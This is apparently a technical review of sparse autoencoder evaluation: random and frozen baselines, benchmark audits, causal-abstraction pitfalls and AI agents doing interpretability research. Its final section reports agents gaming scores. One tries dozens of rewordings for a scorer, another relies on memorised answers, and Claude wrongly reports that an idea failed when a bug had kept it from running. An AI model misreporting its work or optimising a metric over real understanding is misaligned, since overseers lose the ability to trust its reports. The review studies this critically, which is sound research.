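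RAVEL tests whether researchers can edit latents to change one fact in a language model's output without changing related facts. In an example from Korznikov and colleagues, the researcher tries to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The researcher runs the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

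The choice of latents to copy comes from a mask, an on-off switch for each latent that the researcher trains for this purpose. The edit changes the activation by

$$\Delta x = \sum_{j \in \text{mask}} \left( z_j^{\text{Tokyo}} - z_j^{\text{Paris}} \right) d_j$$

With an L0 of 160, around 300 latents may be active on one city or the other. No single latent has to represent "country", because the mask is trained on examples to select a subset whose combined effect changes the country more than the language. Some of the success therefore comes from training the mask, even if the dictionary is untrained.

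An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for never changing the intended fact and 1 for always preserving the others. Relative to that baseline, the trained SAE in the table gains 0.22 and the Soft-Frozen version 0.23. The Frozen Encoder gains 0.14, about two thirds as much as the trained SAE, which is substantial for random patterns. The two Frozen Decoders gain only about a quarter as much. The paper calls the Frozen Decoder's scores of 0.57 to 0.62 at higher values of L0 surprisingly good, but an edit that did nothing would get most of that score.

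On the other two layers, editing barely worked with any dictionary. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. One Llama baseline, a JumpReLU Frozen Decoder, evidently failed to train. It had zero explained variance and exactly 50% probing accuracy, but its editing score was 0.485, close to the fully trained version's 0.527. The similar scores on these layers aren't evidence that random dictionaries edit as well as learned ones, because editing barely worked even with the learned ones.

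This leaves layer 12 of Gemma as the only informative case, and only the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE there. At an L0 of 320 it scored as high as 0.78, above the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute much of the editing performance to how well the initial directions cover the space. If that were the main reason, the Frozen Decoder should have done nearly as well, because it has just as many random directions.

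### A narrower conclusion

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs "in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Their revised abstract, which they also used for ICML, reports the same headline scores but concludes that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. They had already written in the original discussion that the work was not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm, so the revision mainly makes the abstract consistent with the discussion.

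The revised conclusion fits the evidence better, because a tie with a frozen baseline discredits the score but not necessarily the dictionary. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) goes further, concluding from this result and other critical studies that current tools cannot distinguish a trained dictionary from a matched baseline. That claim is too broad, because the baselines do much worse on explained variance and on probing with five latents. Training clearly improves the dictionary on these two measures, though not necessarily by recovering the model's own features.

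In the revision, Korznikov and colleagues also recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, evaluate them on the same metrics, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds if possible. They advise reading the gap on each metric separately instead of declaring an overall pass or fail. At 12 hours per SAE, one set of baselines would take about 36 GPU hours at the scale of their experiments. They leave open how to build similar baselines for transcoders and crosscoders, which are related methods with different training objectives.

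Other researchers have begun to use such controls. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes 18 frozen-decoder runs alongside 90 normal ones, on vectors that describe individual pixels in maps of the Earth. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports results for SAEs trained with random decoders on image models. These SAEs left more variance unexplained than normal SAEs in every setting, even though they used more active latents.

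Trained dictionaries beat random ones most clearly on a task outside the usual benchmarks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match corresponding items, such as formal mathematical concepts or terms in different languages, giving more weight to latents that rarely fire. As a control, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one of the same sparsity and width (131,072 latents). They had decided beforehand that the trained SAE had to win at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It won 16 of 17 and tied the other. On formal mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The random dictionary did worse than the original activations without an SAE.

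## Which tests separate meaningful decompositions from meaningless ones

A latent can fire on exactly the right texts and still have no effect on the network's output. In a causal test, a researcher checks for this effect by changing part of the network's activations and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A random network can't do the task, but whether it fails the test depends on how freely the researcher can choose what to change.

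### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm and checks whether the network implements it. For example, if a sentence introduces Juana and then Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". One candidate algorithm uses a single intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

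The researcher runs the network on this base sentence and on a source sentence in which the first-named person is the giver. The researcher then copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable from the source run into the base run, and the network should answer "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

The variable need not sit in particular neurons. The researcher therefore trains an alignment map $\varphi$, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, and lets some of those coordinates stand for the variable. The edited activation is

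$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \varphi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

where "swap" replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source. Training adjusts $\varphi$ until the edited activations give the predicted answers as often as possible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if the map $\varphi$ may be arbitrarily complex. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer. There are only countably many possible texts, and therefore countably many possible swaps, but uncountably many activation vectors lead to each output. A complicated enough map, in effect a lookup table, can therefore send every swapped combination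 to an unused vector that produces the required answer.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover random networks, which Sutter and colleagues tested experimentally. On the name task, their maps reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialized Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task, and the maps were less accurate with the trained versions of these models than with the random ones. The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step, including step 0. On a different task, deciding whether pairs of vectors are equal, the most complex map reached over 80% with a small random network, where guessing gives about 50%.

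### What simpler maps restore

If $\varphi$ can only rotate the activations, the variable has to correspond to a few directions, and the map is much less able to solve the task by itself. In the 410M model, accuracy with such linear maps roughly followed the model's own skill and came close to 100% only at the end of training. The restriction therefore makes accuracy depend more on what the network has learned, though imperfectly, since Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself.

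Restricting the maps to linear ones also affects the conclusions. On the equality task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first two, but the difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. The linear result alone would seem to show where the network computes equality. Researchers can't tell which result to believe unless they already know that the network stores the variable linearly.

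Another possible restriction is to require that the map work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned maps failed. This test helps detect memorization, but it can identify meaningless matches only if maps for trained networks pass it more often than maps for random ones.

Even linear maps can fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how with two-digit addition. Suppose the activations have a coordinate $s$, which is +1 if the ones digits carry and −1 if they don't, and the network never uses $s$ to add. Suppose there is also a coordinate $t$, normally 0, which raises the answer by 10 if someone pushes it above 1 and lowers it by 10 if someone pushes it below −1. Now choose the map $(s,\ t) \mapsto (s,\ t - s)$ and swap the first coordinate. Undoing the map gives

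$$t' = t_{\text{base}} + (s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{base}})$$

If only the source carries, $t'$ is 2 and the answer rises by 10. If only the base carries, $t'$ is −2 and the answer falls by 10, so 27 + 64 becomes 81 instead of 91. If both carry or neither does, the answer stays the same. An algorithm with a carry variable would behave the same way, so the match is perfect, although the link between $s$ and $t$ exists only in the map.

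In Llama-3.1-8B, pure rotations couldn't fit the carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map found lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size gave 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The drop may therefore be real, but it is far too small for a subspace that holds the carry. However, networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

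A better safeguard is to try the same kind of map on an algorithm that nobody believes the model uses. In Pythia-1B, the researchers found a strong match for the rule that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are", which no competent model of English follows. If a map can fit this rule, its success on a plausible rule is little evidence that the model uses that rule. They also suggest checking which regions unedited inputs lie in. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the addition case, all the inputs lay in a region where the answer stays the same, as in the example above, where $t$ is always 0 before the swap.

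### One network, many circuits

A different approach starts from the network and looks for a circuit, a subset of its neurons and connections that reproduces the behavior on its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives a single answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit.

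One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates consistent with their activations in 535.8 different ways on average, or 45,543 in total. The study also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where they fit. Both fit perfectly under intervention, in a combined 159 different places.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, so the count probably overstates the number of distinct explanations. But both algorithms passed, and they can't both be the one the network runs. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't settle which interpretation was correct either.

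Training the network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must use the same neurons for many tasks. However, the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues accept that having many explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It does matter when someone claims that certain latents are the network's own units, because a different set of latents could pass the same test.

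### Agreement between training runs

A researcher can retrain an SAE from a different random seed and count how many of its features reappear. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a study by Paulo and Belrose that found only about 30% do.

30% is far above chance, since two random dictionaries would share almost nothing. Korznikov and colleagues' Soft-Frozen Decoder should also show low agreement between seeds. If two of its latents from different seeds both had a cosine of 0.67 with the same feature, their cosine with each other would be only about $0.67^2 \approx 0.45$.

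However, undertrained SAEs can agree barely more than random dictionaries do. The gap in agreement between trained and random dictionaries at the same size and training budget is therefore more informative than the raw percentage.

Low agreement between two dictionaries doesn't prove that their latents are wrong. If every latent were correct but each dictionary covered a random 30% of the network's features, only about 30% of the latents in one would appear in the other. Real SAEs are more likely to learn frequent features, which should make correct dictionaries overlap more than random coverage would, so some of the disagreement probably reflects error.

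High agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds doesn't prove that their features are right, because all the runs can make the same mistake. With any seed, an SAE that merges "animal" and "dog" has a lower training loss than one that keeps them apart. Agreement also doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. A transformer with random weights gives each token a fixed vector, so separate SAEs trained on it would probably agree on many word detectors.

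### Whether larger dictionaries keep the same units

If a dictionary's latents are the network's own units, a larger dictionary should keep them and add any that were missing. Researchers call such units canonical, meaning they don't depend on a choice like dictionary size. If the larger dictionary instead replaces a "dog" latent with "poodle" and "husky" latents, at least one of the two dictionaries has the wrong units.

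Moving latents between dictionaries can distinguish these cases. Suppose every dog token contains a direction $d$ of length 1, and poodles also contain a direction $p$ of length 0.5, perpendicular to $d$. The small dictionary has a latent for $d$, and the large one has a latent for $d + p$.

| Reconstruction of a poodle token, $d + p$ | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary | $d$ | 0.25 |
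| Small dictionary plus the "poodle" latent | $2d + p$ | 1 |
| Small dictionary with "poodle" in place of "dog" | $d + p$ | 0 |

Adding the new latent increases the error because the small dictionary already contains most of it, but swapping it in reduces the error. This pattern is a sign of splitting. Adding a latent for something the small dictionary lacks entirely would reduce the error without a swap.

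The test shows that a latent splits, but not whether the coarser or finer latents are correct. Reconstruction error is lower with "poodle", but adding latents usually lowers the error whether or not the network treats poodles as a unit. Trivial latents can also easily stay stable across dictionary sizes, because a detector for one token has little left to split. A random network's latents might therefore look more canonical than a trained network's.

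### Practical tasks and simple baselines

Another test is whether a decomposition helps with a task, regardless of whether it finds the network's true units. The natural comparison is with a method that doesn't use a decomposition, such as a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

SAEs have done poorly in these comparisons. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that probes built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression, even when training data were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. Good features might be expected to help in all of these conditions. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were worse at steering a model's output than both prompting and adding the average difference between two classes of activations. A Google DeepMind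 team reported similar results on a safety-related probing task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

A dictionary that performs worse than a probe isn't necessarily meaningless. The probe learns from labels for one concept and can use the whole activation vector, while the SAE has to cover all concepts and discards part of the activation. But the results do undermine the argument that SAEs must have found the right units because they are so useful. Outperforming probes would be better evidence that SAEs had found the right units, but not conclusive, since latents that divide features in the wrong places can still be good detectors.

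Trained SAEs do beat a random dictionary, which is an easier baseline. Using five latents, an SAE from Gemma Scope classified texts with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for a random SAE with the same L0. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the random SAE's improvement over guessing was about two thirds of the trained SAE's.

### An audit of SAEBench

David Chanin's 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the benchmark suite itself. It covered six of SAEBench's metrics and used three checks:

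- **Reseeding.** Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. Any difference between the scores is noise.
- **Known features.** Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial data and compared their scores with how well they had recovered the true features. This check can't cover explanation scores or fact editing.
- **Training.** Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly as they trained. A good metric should rise, and should distinguish different SAEs by more than it fluctuates.

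Two metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), failed badly. TPP trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then deletes the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this degrades that classifier than the others. SCR starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away.

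When $N$ was 50 or more, TPP scores fell during training for every SAE Chanin tested. At the standard setting of 10, TPP's correlation with recovery of the true directions was −0.03. The correlation was higher (+0.42) on a control that used features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With $N$ at 500, SCR's correlation with recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

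The most reliable metric was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. It uses 113 data sets instead of five and chooses the classifier's settings by testing them on held-out parts of the training data (cross-validation). The table shows how much some of the metrics varied when Chanin scored the same SAE again. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is significant at the 95% level.

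| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

A metric with low noise on one SAE may still not be useful for comparing several. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance variation. Four of those seven were reconstruction scores, two were versions of sae-probes, and one was fact editing. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

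The audit's most direct test of a meaningless dictionary is in an appendix, where Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The explanation score stayed at 0.790, as expected, and both probing metrics, including sae-probes, were also unaffected. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002, and the fact-editing score (RAVEL) fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The most reliable metric therefore failed to detect an obviously broken dictionary, while one of the two rejected metrics detected it. A test needs to be both reliable and sensitive to the particular kind of error, and a metric can have one of these properties without the other.

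### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general framework for these problems. Its title refers to a 2009 salmon scan that contributed to a wider reassessment of methods in neuroscience, where a later study found that research groups given the same data and question reached different results. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than uncorrected comparisons, because the data often don't determine a single explanation.

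It proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate, like a quantity in a statistical model. The researcher has to state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. If $q(C)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the quality of $e$ is its average error over the chosen questions:

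$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(q(C),\ S_e(q))\big]$$

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed candidates has the lowest error. If the only question about the XOR network is whether a circuit gives the right output, all 85 circuits have zero error, so the explanation is not identifiable. Likewise, only questions about dogs can separate "animals" from "animals other than dogs" as descriptions of the "animal" latent. Identifiability therefore depends in large part on the questions, which the researcher must choose.

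To guard against false discoveries, the paper compares the trained network's score with the scores of $B$ randomized copies. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

The researchers applied this test to linear probes on BERT, using 20 randomized copies. Probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers passed. A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the location of places from their names, and the final layers did clearly better than copies that kept the learned embeddings but had random layers. So the test rejects some results but not all.

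With only 20 copies, though, the test is coarse, because a single copy that scores well by chance raises $p$ from 0.048 to 0.095. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers also creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. A standard correction would require $p$ to be at most $0.05/12 \approx 0.004$, which takes at least 239 copies. Training that many is practical for small probes but not for SAEs that take days to train.

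### Reporting a score as a margin

The explanation scores from Chanin's appendix show how to apply this to an SAE. Chanin scored each version three times, and the ± values are standard deviations over those runs.

| Version of the SAE | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 ± 0.010 |
| Random, with the same L0 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| Trained, with the decoder shuffled | 0.790 ± 0.005 |

The trained SAE's margin over the random one is $0.790 - 0.694 = 0.096$. For three runs of each, the 95% uncertainty is

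$$2.78 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.010^2 + 0.012^2}{3}} \approx 0.025$$

where 2.78 is the multiplier from the t-distribution for samples this small. A score of "0.790" thus becomes "0.096 ± 0.025 above a random SAE". On SAEBench's sets of 14 texts, that is about 1.3 fewer mistakes. It is also 31% of the distance from the random SAE to a perfect score. The random SAE did slightly worse than a scorer that always answers "None", which would get 71%.

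The margin over the shuffled version is 0.000 ± 0.018. Reporting both margins would make clear that the score is evidence about the encoder but not the decoder.

Three runs can't establish that TPP fell when the decoder was shuffled, though Chanin counts it among the metrics that detect the shuffle. TPP went from 0.046 to 0.004, with standard deviations of 0.029 and 0.008, so the same calculation gives a margin of 0.042 ± 0.048.

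A margin also depends on the choice of null model. On fact editing, the trained SAE scores 0.407 ± 0.007 higher than the shuffled one, but only about 0.2 higher than an edit that does nothing, which would score 0.5. The shuffled SAE is an unusually weak baseline, presumably because its edits also disturb facts that should stay the same.

These uncertainties cover only the noise from rescoring the same SAE, not differences between training runs or between random SAEs. With only one random SAE, the p-value above can't be lower than 1/2, however large the margin. Producing 20 random SAEs would take little compute, since they need no training beyond setting a threshold. Frozen baselines are a harder test, but they have to be trained.

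The table compares the tests by the null models or controls they have faced and the errors they can still miss.

| Test | Null model or control | Result | How a wrong decomposition can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to an algorithm, any map | Random Pythia models | 100% on the name task | The map solves the task itself |
| Match to an algorithm, linear map | Earlier training steps; a false grammar rule | Rose with the model's skill, but the false rule also fit | The map joins unrelated directions |
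| Removing a subspace | Random subspaces | Addition accuracy 98.8% against 99.1% | Removal also damages other features that share the subspace |
| Circuit accuracy | Every other circuit in the network | 85 perfect circuits for XOR | Rival circuits score equally well |
| Agreement across seeds | Random dictionaries | About 30% of features recur, against almost none by chance | Every run makes the same mistake |
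| Stability across dictionary sizes | None | Larger dictionaries often split latents | Single-word latents have little left to split |
| Probing with five latents | Random SAE; shuffled decoder | 0.858 against 0.744 and 0.857 | The decoder plays no part |
| Explanation score | Random SAE; shuffled decoder | Margins of 0.096 and 0.000 | The decoder plays no part, and random texts rarely expose a broad description |
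| Fact editing | Shuffled decoder; Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.697 against 0.290; a tie with the Soft-Frozen Decoder | A trained mask combines imprecise latents |
| Practical tasks | Linear probes; prompting | SAEs usually lost | Wrong units can still be useful |
| Comparison with randomized networks | 20 random copies of BERT | Sentiment failed; parts of speech passed in the middle layers | The network has learned something, but the units are wrong |

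## What agents do when given these scores

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools or runs code and uses the results to choose its next step. Researchers have started to give agents interpretability work, often with the goal of raising a score.

When the score rises, the agent may have made a real improvement, which should also show up on new data and in tests the agent never saw. It may instead have overfitted, so that its changes help only on the benchmark it was working on, or looked good only by luck. The score can also rise reliably without anyone understanding the network better, because it rewards something other than understanding. Testing on new data can expose overfitting but not a badly chosen score, because the score rewards the wrong thing on any data.

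### Improving autoencoders against known features

Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, told Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench and left it running overnight. In each round Claude chose an idea, implemented it, trained an SAE (about 20 minutes on one GPU) and wrote a report. Chanin sometimes edited the instructions to add or remove ideas.

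Because the true features of this artificial data are known, the agent could work toward two scores that measure recovery directly. One is F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The "animal" latent that misses dogs has an F1 of 0.89, because all of its detections are correct ($P = 1$) and it detects 80% of animal tokens ($R = 0.8$).

The other score, MCC, compares directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with features one to one, in whatever way gives the highest total similarity, and average over the pairs:

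$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \left| \cos(f_i, d_j) \right|$$

A latent can score well on F1 and badly on MCC. The "dog" latent that absorbed the "animal" direction fires on exactly the right tokens, so its F1 as a dog detector is 1, but its cosine with the true "dog" direction is only 0.71.

The best earlier design, Matryoshka, had an F1 of 0.88. The agent reached 0.95 by the first morning and 0.97 within another day, matching simple classifiers trained on the correct labels. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimates that an SAE with 4,096 latents can reach an MCC of only about 0.87, even with a perfect encoder, so the agent achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement.

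Five changes produced these gains, and only two were the agent's own ideas.

| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active latents and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Partly separate the training of Matryoshka's nested groups | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Correct the encoder's first guess | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
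| Give more weight to badly reconstructed samples | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts (a very small gain) |
| Sort latents by how often they fire before forming the nested groups | Chanin |

The new encoder impressed Chanin most. Claude found *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010), which Chanin hadn't known, and adapted its method, LISTA, to SAEs. A standard encoder works in one step. The agent's version encodes the activation, measures what the reconstruction got wrong, and adjusts. If $h$ holds the latents' values before BatchTopK selects the strongest, and $\hat{x}$ is the first reconstruction, the adjusted values are

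$$h' = h + 0.3\, W^{\text{enc}} (x - \hat{x})$$

BatchTopK then selects again from $h'$.

This can help when two latents' directions overlap. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.3, each latent's encoder pattern equals its decoder direction, and only the first latent's feature is present, at strength 1. The first step gives values of 1 and 0.3, and the 0.3 comes entirely from interference. If both latents pass the first selection, the reconstruction contains 0.3 too much of the second direction. The correction lowers the second value to 0.21 but the first only to 0.97, so the false activation is more likely to drop out in the second selection.

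A single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, or with a learned step size in place of 0.3, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well. Matching pursuit had failed in the same way. Claude and Chanin could tell from F1 and MCC that these versions were worse. An agent told to raise explained variance would have had good reason to keep them.

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, gave agents a task much closer to that one. Their system runs research projects from idea to written paper, and one of their five test tasks was to improve a TopK SAE's reconstruction at fixed sparsity on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The agents also had to preserve the model's behavior and keep the latents in use. Those conditions rule out some bad solutions, such as a dictionary in which most latents never fire, but they don't rule out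 a dictionary that absorbs general features into specific ones.

A language model then reviewed each paper. On four of the five tasks, including the SAE one, papers whose methods scored higher tended to get better reviews. If an agent had found a wrong dictionary with excellent reconstruction, its paper would probably have gotten a good review.

### How much of the gain is luck or overfitting

In a comment on Chanin's post, another researcher reported reaching an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark with a group of Claude agents. Their method needs no retraining. It tests each active latent and switches it off if removing it would not hurt the reconstruction, which eliminates about a third of the active latents. The simple classifiers' 0.97 was therefore not the highest achievable score. The researcher had not tried the method on SAEs for a real language model.

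Another commenter objected that many of the gains reported for automated research are probably noise, because agents can try far more ideas than people. In one project that used an automated search to improve probes, a large early gain was due to chance. In a demonstration by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the last improvement an agent found came from changing the random seed.

When the same SAE is rescored on SAEBench's single-latent probing metric, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.009. If an agent made 50 changes that do nothing and scored each one once, the best would score about 0.02 above average by luck alone. Differences between training runs would increase this gap.

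Luck could explain the smallest of the five changes, but less plausibly the whole rise from 0.88 to 0.97. Chanin agreed that the study probably includes some noise, but argued that the method is still worth using if one result in ten is a real insight.

Retraining the winning SAE with fresh seeds would show how much of its score was luck, but not whether the agent had tuned the SAE to this one artificial model, with its particular frequencies, correlations and hierarchy. Chanin suspects some of this tuning happened, and planned to build a range of artificial models with different properties.

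Results on a real language model were mixed. The new encoder seemed to break with the step size of 0.3, and with smaller steps Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. SAEBench's metrics often gave conflicting results for the same change, and evaluating one change properly can cost over $1,000 in computing. The agent improved feature recovery on the artificial data, but nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to real networks.

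Claude was also too confident about its own experiments. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude reported that the idea had failed. It found the mistake only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code had run.

### Descriptions written for a scorer

When the task is to describe latents, an agent has only a language model's predictions to go by. Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) studied this case. They first checked by hand the descriptions that Delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline for describing and scoring latents, gave for 50 latents from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. They found 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the latent is mainly about predicting the next token, three were hard to read, and two were wrong.

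They then built an agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5, with tools to avoid these faults. It could write texts that should or shouldn't activate a latent, look for counterexamples, and score its own drafts. It could also steer the model by strengthening or weakening the latent as the model generated text, and see what changed. Human interpretability researchers wrote descriptions of the same latents, using similar tools on the public website Neuronpedia.

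The table gives mean scores over 27 latents. The third column is a score based on text embeddings.

| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary compares 58% for the humans with 82% and 84% for the automated methods, but the 58% is for detection alone and the other two figures are averages. The humans' average was 68%, still far below the automated methods.

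One latent fires on the phrase "so far". Delphi's description was just that phrase, and scored 97.5% on detection. The human description added "thus far" and the "to" in "to date", and scored 59%. Mistakes about two rarer phrases could hardly explain a 38-point gap, so the scoring model, also Claude Haiku 4.5, most likely misapplied the longer description. A human worked out that another latent predicts a next token related to applications. That description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input texts scored 85.5%.

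Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE's latents limits how well any description can score. This has some support, since the best of the three descriptions averaged about 92% for latents that fire mostly on one token but only 77% for latents that fire on many different tokens. But if all three methods were near that limit, they should have scored about the same, and the human descriptions scored 14 points below the agent's. A scorer that does poorly with detailed descriptions would explain that gap better.

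The humans' descriptions may also be less accurate than they seem. Parkhamchuk and Payne rate these descriptions as better on five criteria of their own, and the experts wrote them to meet those criteria. A more convincing evaluation would be a blind test in which people use each description to predict where the latent fires.

The agent's designers had included steering specifically for latents that matter through their effect on the output. But the agent seldom used it, because the results didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. On one latent, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then tried 45 rewordings in a row without investigating further, for a gain of two percentage points. In several runs, it found a correct description partway through and ended with a worse one. As the researchers revised its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's.

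A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one outscored both Delphi and the agent. If choosing among styles is enough to do that, a higher score is weak evidence that anyone has investigated the latent well. No amount of new text would fix this, since the scorer would presumably still give the short description a higher score.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports clearer gains from refinement. The agent starts with a one-shot description of a latent, revises it up to four times, and ranks all the versions by seven measures. A revised version ranked first for 83% of latents with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

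But there were four revisions and only one original. If all five were equally good and their scores unrelated, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first 34 to 39% of the time, more often than any single revision. Revisions of the same description are probably similar, which would make 80% too strict a standard. The agent may therefore still have helped with the stronger models. Comparing the original directly with one revision would be more informative. Steering was optional here too, and by default it did not affect the ranking.

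### Circuit explanations and remembered answers

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) instead compared an agent's explanations with published research. For each of six published analyses of circuits in language models, they told the agent which components belong to the circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. Most of these components were attention heads, which move information from one token to another. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could look at where a head attends, translate intermediate activations into predicted words, and replace a component's output with its output on a different text. GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions each answer matched.

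The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component and did fairly well, but no better overall than a single request to the same model with a fixed set of experimental results. The researchers argue that comparing only final answers gives the agent no credit for designing better experiments. This is a fair criticism of the score, but it doesn't show that the extra experiments produced better explanations.

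The published answers were an unreliable standard. One of the six analyses labels a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that accurately reported these results would lose points for disagreeing with the published analysis.

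Claude had also memorized some of the answers. One task was the same kind of name completion that Sutter and colleagues used. Without running any experiments, Claude listed the heads in the circuit for this task by layer and number, along with their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering this circuit. For another circuit, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

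Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was using its experiments at all by mixing the results with scrambled copies. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent wasn't answering purely from memory. The steady accuracy below 70% is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recovered the true pattern from noisy data or relied on memory.

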